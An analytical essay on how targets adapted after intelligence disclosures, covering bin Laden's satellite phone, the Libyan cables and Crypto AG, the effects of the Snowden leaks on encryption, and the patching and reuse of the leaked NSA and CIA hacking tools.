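Bin Laden may have learned from the 1998 missile strikes that the Americans could locate his satellite phone as well as listen to his calls. The Center for Public Integrity's *How the Plotters Slipped U.S. Net* reports that amateurs could listen to calls on Inmarsat, the network he used, with a homemade antenna and a shop-bought scanner. It suggests that he may not have known that American satellites could pinpoint the phone while it was logged on. Ronald Kessler writes that President Clinton ordered the attack partly on the basis of the phone's location. If so, the government itself may have compromised the method by using it to aim missiles.

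The phone bills could narrow the possible explanations. Dawn's *Al Qaeda bills helping in probe* reports that American investigators obtained the billing records for 1996 to 1998, but neither Ronald Kessler nor Bergen cites them. A last call on 18 August, before the missiles landed, would favour the *Post* story over the strikes as the explanation. A last call on 20 August would leave both explanations open. No date could rule out the simpler possibility that bin Laden went quiet because he had just bombed two embassies and expected retaliation.

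The loss itself was probably serious. General Michael Hayden, then NSA director, called it a setback of "inestimable consequences" and blamed press reports from 1998, though he didn't identify a specific one.

### An intercepted exchange in August 2013

In early August 2013 the United States closed 19 embassies and consulates because of an al-Qaeda plot. The *New York Times* knew which al-Qaeda leaders the Americans had overheard, but on 2 August it agreed to withhold their names. On 4 August McClatchy Newspapers identified the leaders as Ayman al-Zawahiri, who had succeeded bin Laden, and Nasser al-Wuhayshi, the head of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen.

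By the end of September, analysts had detected a sharp drop in al-Qaeda's use of a major channel the United States was monitoring. Unnamed officials described the drop in *Al-Qaida plot leak has undermined US intelligence* (2013), a *New York Times* article reprinted by the student newspaper The Tech. Al-Qaeda therefore took at most eight weeks to adapt. The officials gave no figures and did not say when the drop began. One of them said the "switches weren't turned off" but the quality of the communications had declined.

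The first stories from Edward Snowden's files appeared in June, two months before McClatchy's report. If they had caused the drop, use of the channel should have started falling in June or July. Analysts told the *Times* that terrorists had spent those weeks mostly talking about the disclosures. This is fairly good evidence that the Snowden stories were not the main cause, especially as it came from a government that was publicly condemning Snowden. But a group may need more than two months to change how it communicates. Other officials thought the Snowden stories and McClatchy's report had probably both contributed to the drop, according to Hot Air's *U.S. intel* (2013).

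Comparing this channel's weekly message counts with those of a channel that McClatchy's report did not expose could help separate the two causes, but no such counts are public.

Such counts would not fully establish whether press reports caused a drop in traffic, because there were at least two other possible causes. Al-Qaeda could tell from the embassy closures that the Americans knew about the plot, even without the press reports. People planning an attack also have more to discuss before the planned date than after it, so some of the traffic might have disappeared anyway.

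Al-Qaeda also had to guess which method the Americans had used. Within days the *Daily Beast* reported that the Americans had listened to a conference call among more than 20 al-Qaeda leaders and allies. The law professor Goldsmith (2013) noted in *A Hard-To-Justify Leak* that the same article said an earlier message between Zawahiri and Wuhayshi had gone by courier. The Christian Science Monitor's *Does Ayman al-Zawahiri have a bulk calling rate?* called the story of a conference call very strange. Weeks later, officials told reporters that the exchange had come from a storage device carried by a captured courier. Hot Air's commentator suspected that the officials were trying to convince al-Qaeda that nobody was listening live. The reported drop in traffic suggests that any such attempt failed.

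### President Reagan and the Libyan cables

On 5 April 1986 a bomb exploded in La Belle, a West Berlin discotheque popular with American soldiers. On 14 April, as American aircraft were bombing Libya, Reagan said on television that on 25 March Tripoli had ordered its mission in East Berlin to carry out an attack. He said the mission had announced the attack on 4 April and reported success the next day. A Libyan official with access to the message log could have checked each date against it.

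On 18 April Tripoli told the foreign posts of one Libyan organisation, al-Marafiq, to stop sending enciphered messages. The air raid could have prompted the order, as the missile strikes could have in bin Laden's case, but the disclosure explains it much better. An air attack gives a government reason to disperse its aircraft and move its leaders, but no particular reason to distrust its ciphers. Newspapers were also reporting on the intercepts that month, so the president's speech may not have been the only cause.

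An earlier, vaguer American disclosure apparently did not have this effect. Libyan and East German officials met on 26 March to discuss the plans, and the next day the State Department warned East Germany's envoy that Libyans were preparing an attack. According to files of the Stasi, the East German secret police, the warning convinced the East Germans that the Americans had an informer in the planning group. The Libyans still sent the messages of 4 and 5 April. The comparison is imperfect because the East Germans may not have passed the warning on, but they knew something had leaked and wrongly blamed an informer.

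The leaks also made intelligence less useful to American officials. The NSA began sending its terrorism reports only on paper, to a short list of readers. State Department and White House staff complained that the reports arrived too slowly, and the agency had to relax the rules.

Libya encrypted its messages on machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company with customers in more than 100 countries. In February 2020 the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so they could read customers' messages. Reagan had therefore endangered a source on dozens of governments to justify an air raid.

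Most of that source survived. Iran, another customer, became suspicious after the Libyan affair, but its first known action came in March 1992, almost six years after the speech, when it arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler. The Germans sold their share of the company soon afterwards, while the CIA kept its own until 2018. The speech showed that someone could read Libyan cables but not how, so a customer could reasonably have suspected a stolen key, a careless clerk or an informer. Replacing every cipher machine in a foreign service is also much more expensive than telling a few posts to stop transmitting.

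### A leak that revealed only the result

On 17 November 1985 the *Washington Post* reported that Nicaragua's socialist government had received at least two Polish helicopters and that one carried rocket launchers. Deborah Maklowski, an NSA analyst, had just written a secret report on the deal. In 2004 she recalled in the agency's internal newsletter that the *Post* had printed her text word for word except for the classification. The Intercept published her account from the Snowden files in *Reagan Administration “Cavalierly” Leaked NSA Signals Intelligence*.

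Maklowski guessed that the White House had released the report to win votes in Congress for the rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. The article attributed its information to government officials with access to intelligence, which supports her guess. She was outraged that the release had put "a fragile SIGINT source" at risk, but she did not report that Poland or Nicaragua changed anything. The article gave the two governments little to act on, because it described the helicopters and cited "intelligence reports", which could have meant a photograph or an informer in the Polish arms agency as easily as an intercept.

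Officials sometimes try to keep the source of intelligence unclear when they publish it. In September 2023 the White House decided to reveal a Serbian military build-up near Kosovo. Time reports that National Security Council staff first edited the details to obscure their source, and that clearance took two days. Reagan, by contrast, gave the dates of individual messages and named the offices that sent and received them.

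### The general case for harm

James Bruce, the denial specialist, made the best-known argument against press leaks in *The Consequences of Permissive Neglect*, published in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 2003. He argued that the American press reveals both how secret intelligence works and how to defeat it, and he wanted the government to prosecute journalists who publish classified information. According to the extracts in AlterNet's *Escalating Secrecy Wars* (2003), he wrote that about a hundred leaks since 2000 had damaged the work of the agency that analysed satellite imagery, and that dozens more had helped adversaries develop countermeasures to satellites. These counts of leaks don't show how many countermeasures followed, or which leak led to which countermeasure.

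In 2005 the Robb-Silberman commission, which investigated the intelligence failures over Iraq's weapons, similarly found that unauthorised disclosures had "significantly impaired the effectiveness of our collection systems". Secrecy News' *WMD Commission* (2005) pointed out that Bruce was on the commission's staff, which makes this weaker corroboration than it seems. The commission also complained about authorised disclosures, including intelligence shared with foreign governments and public announcements of satellite launches. The Libyan case supports that complaint, since a watched government can learn as much from a president's disclosure as from a leak.

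More specific evidence comes from Ross, in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, a 2011 book from the US government's National Intelligence University. A government committee on denial and deception sponsored the series in which it appeared, and Bruce had been the committee's vice chairman, so this source is not fully independent either. Ross gives seven examples of damage to collection methods. In four of them, the watched party reportedly did something in response:

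- In January 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the United States could monitor Soviet missile countdowns. The Soviets cut the countdowns from eight hours to four, which left American aircraft too little time to reach the splashdown area. The Americans had to rebuild an airfield in Alaska to recover part of what they had lost.
- In September 1971 the columnist Jack Anderson revealed that the United States was listening to calls from Soviet leaders' limousines. The Soviets then began to encrypt them.
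- In early 1975 the press exposed the CIA's attempt to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from the Pacific. Soviet ships began to patrol the site, and the CIA gave up its plan to return.
- In September 2007 ABC News reported that the US government had obtained a bin Laden video before al-Qaeda released it. Al-Qaeda's security staff reportedly ordered an end to the use of Obelisk, a network of websites that outsiders had penetrated.

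The submarine case is the most convincing of these because the Soviets had no other obvious reason to guard that patch of ocean, although it did not involve communications. The Obelisk case is also good evidence if the reports of an order are accurate, since the order came from al-Qaeda itself. The countdown case is less clear, because any missile force wants to launch faster and Soviet crews were gaining experience with their first intercontinental missile.

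In the other three examples, Ross reports no response he can link to the leak. One is the June 2006 *New York Times* story on secret American monitoring of international bank transfers. Ross cites a captured al-Qaeda memo containing complaints about tighter financial outlets. The memo suggests financial controls were hurting al-Qaeda, but it does not show that the article helped the group avoid them.

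Ross chose his examples to illustrate harm, so they cannot show how often leaks have an effect. He also quotes a 2002 memo in which the CIA reported that captured al-Qaeda members had changed their practices because of what they learned from the press about American capabilities. This is direct evidence about motive, but the quoted passage doesn't name any article or any channel they abandoned.

Officials have seldom given the public specific examples of terrorists changing how they communicate because of leaks. GBH's *Big Data Firm Says It Can Link Snowden Data to Changed Terrorist* (August 2014) noted that officials had been saying for nearly a year that Snowden had helped terrorists, without offering such examples. Nicholas Rasmussen, director of the National Counterterrorism Center, later told a Senate committee that terrorists had changed email addresses, adopted new encryption or stopped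 communicating in their old ways. He blamed "the Snowden leaks and other disclosures" together and, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), left the examples for a classified session.

Keeley (2024), in a journal for former intelligence officers, argues, much as Daniel Hale's prosecutors did, that publication informs every foreign service at once. This assumption is reasonable for states but less safe for a group like al-Qaeda in 1998, whose leader was living in a country without internet access.

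The most recent large test is the Discord leak. Jack Teixeira, an American air national guardsman, posted classified documents in an online chat group, and they reached the wider public in April 2023. Some drew on intercepted communications of Russia and American allies. No public evidence shows that any of these governments changed how it communicated as a result, though American officials would have had good reason to keep quiet about such a change. Even a recorded change by Russia would be hard to trace to the leak, because the war in Ukraine gave it other reasons to change its radios and ciphers.

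## What changed in communications after the Snowden disclosures, and how fast?

Internet companies made the largest documented changes. Google and Yahoo encrypted the links between their data centres within months, and over the next few years encryption spread to most web pages and to WhatsApp messages. Some extremist groups released new encryption tools within six months, but they had also released such tools before the leaks. Ordinary users hardly changed their habits, and only a few governments are publicly known to have changed their own communications.

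Newspapers published the Snowden files over many months, so the collection methods became public at different times. In June 2013 they revealed that the NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk and that it obtained users' data from nine American internet companies under a programme called PRISM. They also revealed that month that GCHQ copied traffic from fibre-optic cables under a programme called Tempora. On 31 July they described XKeyscore, a system for searching intercepted internet traffic, and in September they reported the NSA's efforts to weaken commercial encryption. On 30 October the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA and GCHQ were copying data from the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres.

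Encrypting a link protects against a tap on it but not against PRISM, because the company at the end of the link can still read the data and hand it over. End-to-end encryption, which only the sender's and recipient's devices can undo, protects a message's content from both, but it does not hide who is writing to whom.

### Extremist groups

In 2014, two private firms studied whether jihadist groups had reacted to the leaks, and they reached opposite conclusions. Recorded Future's *Al-Qaeda Encryption Technology Part 1* (2014) gives a timeline of the encryption tools these groups had released since 2007. Three new tools followed the leaks. The Global Islamic Media Front, an al-Qaeda publisher, released a program for mobile phones in September 2013. The Islamic State released its own tool in November, and al-Qaeda's Al-Fajr Technical Committee released another in December. Recorded Future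 said the tools appeared within three to five months of the leaks, although December was six months after the first stories.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the cluster. The three main releases in the 77 months before the leaks were Mujahideen Secrets in 2007, its second version in 2008 and a chat plug-in in February 2013. If releases came at random at that rate, the probability of three or more in the next six months would be about 1 in 550. But this calculation ignores minor updates and assumes that nothing except the leaks had changed. The chat plug-in came out four months before the leaks, so al-Qaeda's programmers were already adapting encryption to new uses. The Islamic State was also breaking away from al-Qaeda that autumn, which gave it a reason to want its own tool.

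Flashpoint Partners, which monitors jihadist websites, also plotted the release dates of tools and counted how often forum users mentioned encryption. According to Vice, it searched more than 2.5 million posts on 38 networks and found that mentions declined after the leaks. The chat plug-in of February 2013 had prompted much more discussion. Flashpoint found very little public evidence that the leaks had prompted the new tools, The Register reported in *Jihadi terrorists DIDN'T encrypt their comms 'cos of Snowden leaks*.

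The firms disagreed partly about what counts as a change. Recorded Future counted new programs and new publishers, while Flashpoint looked at the underlying encryption methods, which it thought had hardly changed, and treated the phone and chat versions as extensions of them. Both could be right, but Recorded Future's chief executive, Christopher Ahlberg, called his findings "as close to proof that you can get", according to GBH. The security technologist Bruce Schneier replied that the changes might be ordinary software development.

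Either firm could have been biased. The CIA's investment fund had put money into Recorded Future, and The Intercept notes that critics had accused Flashpoint's analysts of exaggerating threats. That accusation makes Flashpoint's finding that the leaks had little effect somewhat more credible.

The best evidence of a connection is the Global Islamic Media Front's own download page for its phone program, quoted in Recorded Future's *Al-Qaeda Encryption Technology Part 2* (2014). There the group urged users to take precautions because of news that global companies were cooperating with intelligence agencies, which closely matches the PRISM stories. This shows that the group used the leaks to promote the program, though its programmers may have started work before June.

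Neither firm could see private messages, how many people used the tools, or what the agencies had stopped collecting. A fall in public discussion of encryption is also hard to interpret, because more cautious people may discuss it elsewhere. Both firms concentrated on software written by jihadists, but by 2015 Islamic State recruiters were using ordinary phone apps. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the Middle East Media Research Institute had identified at least 115 of the group's members on one such app, Surespot. An Islamic State fighter tweeted that February that the NSA revelations were "really useful" and that the group acted on them. After the first Snowden stories, al-Qaeda's magazine *Inspire* had told followers to stop emailing it and use encrypted messages.

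Brantly and al-'Ubaydi (2015), in *Extremist Forums Provide Digital OpSec Training*, examined more than 40 forum conversations in which jihadists gave each other technical advice, some of it prompted by the Snowden documents. They also collected 24 Arabic training manuals. Because they chose conversations about security, the sample cannot show whether such advice became more common after the leaks. Some advice was mistaken. An Islamic State magazine warned readers off Tor, a network that hides who is visiting which website, for fear that the NSA had compromised it. But the Snowden files included a presentation in which the NSA complained about how hard it was to identify Tor's users.

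American officials described a faster response than either firm found. On 25 June 2013, 19 days after the PRISM story, an intelligence official told CNN that several terrorist groups were trying to change how they communicated because of what they had read. Geller's *NSA leaks had no effect on terrorist tactics, report says* lists this among several such claims. Michael Morell, then the CIA's deputy director, later wrote that sources of communications had dried up "within weeks". Neither official publicly identified a lost channel, and the Defense Intelligence Agency withheld the part of its damage assessment that might have identified one. The analysts who noticed the drop in al-Qaeda's traffic in August 2013 said that until then terrorists had mostly just talked about the disclosures. Perhaps only a few groups changed how they communicated early on.

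### Did encryption stop investigators?

Encryption made investigations harder, but American investigators still caught many of the people who used it. In *Shining Light on the "Going Dark" Phenomenon*, Pereira (2021) studied 181 Islamic State supporters in the United States who had been charged or had died carrying out attacks between 2015 and 2019. Nearly a quarter were known to have used encrypted messaging, and Pereira thinks the true share was higher because court papers don't always mention it.

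Investigators got around encryption mostly by using informants and undercover agents, who had been in contact with at least 64 per cent of the 181 supporters. That share rose from about 54 per cent in 2015 to 80 per cent in 2019. Tips from relatives and other outsiders helped in about 17 per cent of cases. Thirteen of the supporters had been in touch with Islamic State planners abroad, and the authorities stopped nine of their plots without violence. British agents reportedly broke into the phone of one planner, Junaid Hussain, by sending him a link over Surespot.

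These methods sometimes failed, and the FBI could not use them on everyone. Elton Simpson exchanged 109 encrypted messages with a terrorist overseas shortly before he attacked an event in Garland, Texas, in May 2015. The FBI had an undercover source in contact with Simpson but never learned the messages' contents. Watching one suspect around the clock can take 30 to 40 staff, and the bureau reportedly could do this for only 5 to 10 per cent of the 1,000 people who worried it most.

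Pereira's sample leaves out Americans who joined the Islamic State abroad, and it cannot include plotters whom nobody noticed. Encryption would have helped those two groups most, so the sample probably makes investigators look more successful than they were. All the cases date from after Snowden's leaks, so they cannot show whether the leaks made investigators' work harder.

### Companies

The encryption of data-centre links is the clearest case of a leak changing behaviour. Google had approved a plan to encrypt its links in 2012 and sped it up in June 2013. Within about a week of the *Post*'s story of 30 October, Google engineers wrote that the traffic shown in the leaked NSA slides was now encrypted. Yahoo announced its own plan on 18 November, 19 days after the story, and finished by 31 March 2014. Its plan countered a practice that only the leak had revealed, the agencies' tapping of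 private lines that Yahoo had treated as safe. Yahoo could act quickly because it controlled the equipment at both ends and did not need its users to do anything.

Encryption between users and websites has a longer history. HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, protects a page on its way to the reader's browser, although the website can still read everything. The main dates for HTTPS and for end-to-end messaging are these:

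- In January 2010 Google made HTTPS the default in Gmail, a day after announcing that hackers in China had broken into its systems.
- In 2011 Apple introduced iMessage, with end-to-end encryption from the start.
- In July 2013 Facebook finished moving its users to HTTPS, a change it had begun to roll out the previous November.
- In August 2013 Wikipedia began using HTTPS for logged-in users. Its operator had published a timetable the day after the XKeyscore story, which included a slide showing Wikipedia's logo. Other readers had to wait until June 2015.
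- In January 2014 Yahoo made HTTPS the default for its webmail.
- In April 2016 WhatsApp completed end-to-end encryption for its billion users, having started with Android phones in November 2014. Graham (2016), writing about terrorists' use of encryption that June, noted that Google had announced support for the same protocol, which came from the Signal app.

Three of these changes began before June 2013, and Gmail's had more to do with a Chinese intrusion than with any American leak. Wikipedia's operator had already been working towards HTTPS, but it named XKeyscore in its announcement, so the leak clearly affected its timetable.

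Few measurements of encrypted traffic cover the periods both before and after the disclosures began in June 2013. Sandvine, a network equipment company, found that the encrypted share of peak-hour traffic rose between early 2013 and early 2014, from about 2.3 to 3.8 per cent in North America and from about 1.5 to 6.1 per cent in Europe. The shares are small because they measure traffic volume, and most of that was unencrypted video. The European share quadrupled, but a few large websites switching to HTTPS could have caused this.

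Firefox browser statistics measure page loads instead, but the public series starts only after the leaks. At the beginning of 2014, between a quarter and a third of page loads used HTTPS. The share was about 40 per cent at the end of 2015 and about 80 per cent in early 2020. It grew by roughly three to eight percentage points a year in the first two years and by about ten a year after that.

The later, faster growth had other causes. A website needs a digital certificate to use HTTPS, and many owners had not wanted to pay for one or bother installing it. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, began offering free, automated certificates to everyone in December 2015. Its founders had started the project in 2012, before the disclosures. Google had started giving encrypted sites a slight advantage in search results in August 2014, and in 2017 and 2018 its Chrome browser began to label unencrypted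 pages "not secure". Snowden probably helped to win support for all these measures, but the figures don't show how much of the growth came from his influence rather than from the measures themselves.

### The public

Almost two years after the Snowden disclosures, 87 per cent of Americans said they had heard of the surveillance programmes, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden* (2015). Researchers looked at whether people avoided sensitive topics and whether they adopted tools that protect privacy.

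*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) compared Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries before and after June 2013. It found that searches for terms that independent raters had judged sensitive fell by about 5 per cent. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, said that reports of Americans no longer searching for forbidden words were wildly exaggerated, and described a small fall in the United States and none elsewhere. Yet in Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker says that people in America's ten largest trading partners also searched less, both for terms like "anthrax" and for personal ones like "eating disorder". The finding for other countries therefore seems less settled than the American one.

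Penney, in *Chilling Effects*, found a larger effect on Wikipedia. He counted monthly views of 48 English articles on topics such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks from January 2012 to August 2014, and fitted this equation:

views = β₀ + β₁ × (month) + β₂ × (1 after the leaks, 0 before) + β₃ × (months since the leaks) + error

Here β₁ is the trend before the leaks, β₂ the sudden rise or fall in June 2013, and β₃ the change in the trend afterwards. Penney removed the article on Hamas because two wars in Gaza had sharply increased its readership. Views of the other 47 articles fell immediately by just under 25 per cent. They had been rising by about 41,000 a month before June, and afterwards they fell by about 26,000 a month.

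But traffic to the whole of English Wikipedia also fell by 15 per cent that June, so the leaks could account for about 10 points of the drop. Penney also compared 30 of the most sensitive articles with articles about domestic security agencies, which readers should have had less reason to avoid. Traffic to the sensitive articles fell by 26 per cent and traffic to the others by 19, a gap of 7 points. After he corrected for the fact that each month's traffic tends to resemble the previous month's, the falls were 25 and 7 per cent, a gap of 18 points. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but its size depends heavily on the comparison and the statistical method.

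Another problem is that the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent readers to articles on terrorism, and their interest would have faded by summer even without the leaks. Students also read less in June, and the data include only one earlier June for comparison.

Few people adopted tools to protect themselves. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (Preibusch, 2015) used daily data on American users from May 2013 to January 2014, including searches on Microsoft's Bing. The share of users searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the first week after the disclosures. By comparison, the share searching for the royal baby rose by 1.5 percentage points on the day Prince George was born that July. Tor gained at most 15,000 users, an increase of up to 10 per cent that was statistically significant only in the third to fifth weeks.

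These results are compatible with a small fall in sensitive searches. Skipping a Wikipedia article takes no effort, while using Tor means installing it and browsing more slowly. Most people's web use became encrypted anyway because companies changed the default settings.

### Governments

Brazil reacted fastest among the governments that announced a change. On 1 September 2013, the television network Globo reported that the NSA had spied on President Dilma Rousseff's communications. Nine weeks later, on 4 November, Rousseff signed a decree requiring federal agencies to use email and networks run by state bodies. The decree was clearly connected to the leak, because her government had presented the new email system as protection against espionage. But the decree does not show how many officials complied, and Brazil revoked it in 2018.

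Germany took longer to respond. In October 2013 *Der Spiegel* reported that the NSA had targeted Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. In June 2014 the interior ministry said it would end its contract with Verizon, an American company that carried data for government offices, by 2015. One reason it gave was the ties between foreign intelligence agencies and companies that the NSA affair had exposed. German officials had begun ordering encrypted phones before the first Snowden story, so part of their response continued an existing policy.

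In July 2013 the newspaper *Izvestia* reported that Russia's Federal Protective Service, which guards the country's leaders and their communications, was buying 20 typewriters. A source linked the purchase to the leaks, but this is the weakest case because Russian agencies had never entirely stopped using typewriters for secret papers.

Governments have reason to publicise changes that please voters or domestic suppliers, and to keep new ciphers secret. These cases therefore show the shortest publicly documented lags, but states may have made more important changes sooner.

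### Did Snowden speed up encryption by seven years?

On 25 April 2016 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told reporters that the leaks had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by seven years. He said the figure came from the NSA. The Intercept's *Spy Chief Complains That Edward Snowden Sped Up Spread of Encryption* (2016) quotes him as saying that what the agency "had forecasted for seven years ahead, three years ago, was accelerated to now".

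The explanation doesn't clearly support the number. The time gained is

years gained = (year forecast) − (year reached)

Taken literally, Clapper's explanation means that in 2013 the NSA forecast a certain level of encryption for 2020 and the world reached it in 2016, a gain of four years. A gain of seven would require a forecast for 2023. He may have explained it badly, but the NSA has not published the forecast, so nobody outside the agency can check.

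It is also unclear what the NSA was measuring. Amie Stepanovich of the digital rights group Access Now told NBC Bay Area that she didn't know what metric Clapper was using and that he was speculating about what would have happened without the leaks. The cryptographer Matthew Green objected that smartphones and online messaging had already created the conditions for encryption to spread. But he concedes that the revelations had some effect, saying in FCW's *Clapper* (2016) that the NSA's conduct "made the case for deploying" encryption.

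The leaks seem to have sped up the web's adoption of encryption by less than seven years. In the spring of 2016, between 40 and 50 per cent of Firefox page loads used HTTPS. If the web had reached that level only in 2023 without the leaks, the share would have grown by about two percentage points a year from 2014. That is implausibly slow, since Google and Facebook had started encrypting before the leaks and the free certificate project was already under way.

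Clapper's seven-year estimate is more plausible for messaging. He spoke 20 days after WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption, and few forecasters in 2013 would have expected that so soon. Facebook, WhatsApp's owner, did not make end-to-end encryption the default in Messenger until December 2023. But WhatsApp's co-founder Jan Koum explained the decision partly by his childhood in the Soviet Union, where people could not speak freely. The estimate therefore depends largely on when he would have made the same decision without Snowden.

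## How quickly were leaked state hacking tools patched, and how quickly were they reused?

Software makers fixed most of the flaws within about two months of a leak. In the best-known case, Microsoft released the patch a month before the tools became public. Attackers began reusing those tools within days of the leak. Many computer owners never installed the patches, so some leaked tools still worked years later.

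Hacking tools allow better measurements of adaptation lag than satellites or cable taps do. A patch has a date and fixes a particular flaw, so it is usually clear which tool it defeats. Anyone can then scan the internet and count the machines that still have the flaw, whereas American analysts could not count the missiles the Soviets had hidden. However, scans miss machines behind a company's firewall and may count a machine twice if its internet address changes.

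The lag has two parts, one for the vendor (the software's maker) and one for the users:

vendor's lag = (date of the patch) − (date of the compromise)

users' lag = (date an owner installs the patch) − (date of the patch)

Each flaw has one vendor lag, the time from the leak to the patch's release, which is negative if the patch comes out first. Users' lag in installing the patch varies from machine to machine.

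### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools from the Equation Group, a hacking team that researchers generally believe is part of the NSA. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were. Their first batch included an exploit for a flaw in Cisco firewalls that Cisco had not known about. The company confirmed the flaw within days and began releasing fixes less than two weeks after the leak.

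The most damaging tools attacked Windows. One of them, EternalBlue, could take over a computer through the Windows file-sharing service without its user doing anything. The main dates are these:

- In January 2017 the Shadow Brokers published a list of Windows tools they were offering for sale.
- On 14 February Microsoft postponed that month's security updates.
- On 14 March it released the update described in Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017), which closed the flaws behind EternalBlue and three related tools.
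- On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published the tools for anyone to download.
- By 18 April scanners had found more than 30,000 computers infected with DoublePulsar, a backdoor from the same leak.
- On 12 May the WannaCry worm used EternalBlue to spread around the world, encrypting files and demanding payment.
- On 27 June a more destructive program, NotPetya, spread from Ukraine using EternalBlue and a related tool.

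Microsoft patched the flaws 31 days before the tools were published and about two months after the January list. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) pointed out that Microsoft had credited nobody with finding the flaws, although it usually names the finder, and suggested that the NSA must have known a release was possible. A month later the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA had warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, which would mean that the NSA itself prompted the patch.

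On the day of the leak, Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) said that patches already existed for most of the exploits. Three had no patch but did not work on any version of Windows that Microsoft still supported, according to Security Affairs' *Microsoft says it has fixed exploits leaked by Shadow Brokers in March*. Microsoft fixed those three for older versions on 13 June, 60 days after the leak. Another tool, EclipsedWing, relied on a flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2008.

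### Patched flaws on unpatched machines

The DoublePulsar scans show how fast attackers picked up the tools. The security firm Below0Day counted about 30,600 infected machines on 18 April and about 56,600 on 21 April. Another firm, BinaryEdge, counted about 106,000 on 21 April, almost twice Below0Day's figure, and more than 400,000 by 27 April. Microsoft doubted the high figures. No one had scanned for DoublePulsar before the leak, so some of these infections could have been the NSA's own. But the NSA is unlikely to have infected tens of thousands more machines in the week after it lost control of the tool, so most of the increase must have come from new users.

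WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, according to Europol, the European Union's police agency. Microsoft responded by giving everyone a Windows XP patch that it had previously supplied only to customers who paid for extended support. This made little difference to the outbreak, because the security company Kaspersky estimated that about 98 per cent of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which had had a free patch for 59 days when the outbreak began.

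England's health service was one of the worst-hit organisations, even though its IT body had sent hospitals urgent alerts about the patch on 17 March and 28 April. To install an update, a hospital has to restart machines that staff are using, and an old scanner or laboratory device may no longer work afterwards.

NotPetya came 105 days after the patch and still did more damage than WannaCry. Its makers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Once inside a company's network, it spread with the leaked tools and also with passwords it collected from infected machines, which let it reach computers whose owners had patched them. One neglected machine could therefore endanger a whole office. If a share s of machines have the patch, and each owner's failure to install it is independent of the others, the chance that a network of n machines contains at least one unpatched machine is

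1 − sⁿ

If each of the 200 machines on a network independently has a 99 per cent chance of being patched, the chance that at least one is unpatched is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. A high average patching rate may therefore give little protection against a program like NotPetya.

Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from each attack in the billions of dollars. Even so, in May 2019, more than two years after the patch, the search engine Shodan still listed as many as 1.7 million machines on the open internet as vulnerable to the leaked exploits.

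### Other states had some of the tools first

At least one group used a version of one of these tools more than a year before the Shadow Brokers leaked them in April 2017. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes how a group of that name, which Axios links to China, used a version of the DoublePulsar backdoor in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016 and attacked an educational institution in Belgium an hour later. Buckeye delivered the backdoor with its own exploit tool, which used a flaw that Microsoft patched on 14 March 2017, 348 days after Buckeye's first known attack.

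Symantec does not know how Buckeye got the tools. It favors the explanation that the group recorded an Equation Group attack as it crossed a network and rebuilt the tools from the recording. Buckeye's copy differed from the leaked one, and the group never used the Equation Group's software for managing the tools, which it might have done if it had stolen the tools from a server. If this explanation is right, the NSA exposed its method by using it, as the United States may have done when it aimed missiles at bin Laden's satellite phone.

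Buckeye's tool also needed a second Windows flaw, which the group seems to have found on its own. Symantec reported the flaw to Microsoft in September 2018, and Microsoft patched it about six months later, on 12 March 2019. Someone built a new version of the tool 11 days after the patch.

A second case involves the theft of actual files. Itkin and Cohen (2021) traced an exploit used by APT31, another Chinese group, to a 2013 Equation Group exploit in *The Story of Jian*. APT31 had both the 32-bit and 64-bit versions, made its own copy in 2014 and was using it by 2015. The evidence is strong because the copy contained options it never used and a distinctive table of settings that the researchers also found in the Shadow Brokers files.

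Microsoft also patched this flaw in March 2017, in this case because the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin had caught the Chinese copy and reported it. That suggests APT31 had used it against an American target. The NSA lost an exploit that had worked for about four years because APT31 was careless with its copy.

Both groups seem to have used the tools sparingly. Symantec lists Buckeye targets in only five places over a year and a half, while publishing similar tools led to tens of thousands of infections in a week. A state that secretly holds another state's exploit has good reason to be careful, because any attack could lead someone to find the flaw and get it patched.

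### The CIA's tools

WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a collection of CIA hacking documents, on 7 March 2017. It held back most of the working code, so vendors had to identify the flaws from descriptions.

The quickest fix was for Notepad++, a free text editor that the CIA had used to disguise one of its tools. Its developer released a corrected version the day after the leak. Apple said on the evening of the leak that its latest iPhone software already contained patches for many of the flaws. Cisco took ten days to find a serious flaw affecting 318 models of its network switches. It told customers to turn off a remote login feature in the meantime and released corrected software on 8 May, 62 days after the leak.

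The CIA's leaked tools were reused more slowly than the NSA's, probably because there was less code to copy. WikiLeaks published the source code of Hive, a CIA system for controlling hacked computers, in November 2017. Researchers at the Chinese company Qihoo 360 found a modified version in October 2022, almost five years later. Others may have used it earlier without anyone noticing.

The documents also exposed past attacks, a harm that patch dates don't measure. In April 2017 Symantec matched them to earlier attacks on 40 targets in 16 countries, which it had attributed to an unidentified group. Besides patching against future attacks, a target could use the documents to learn that an earlier one had succeeded.

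### Sales to a Russian broker

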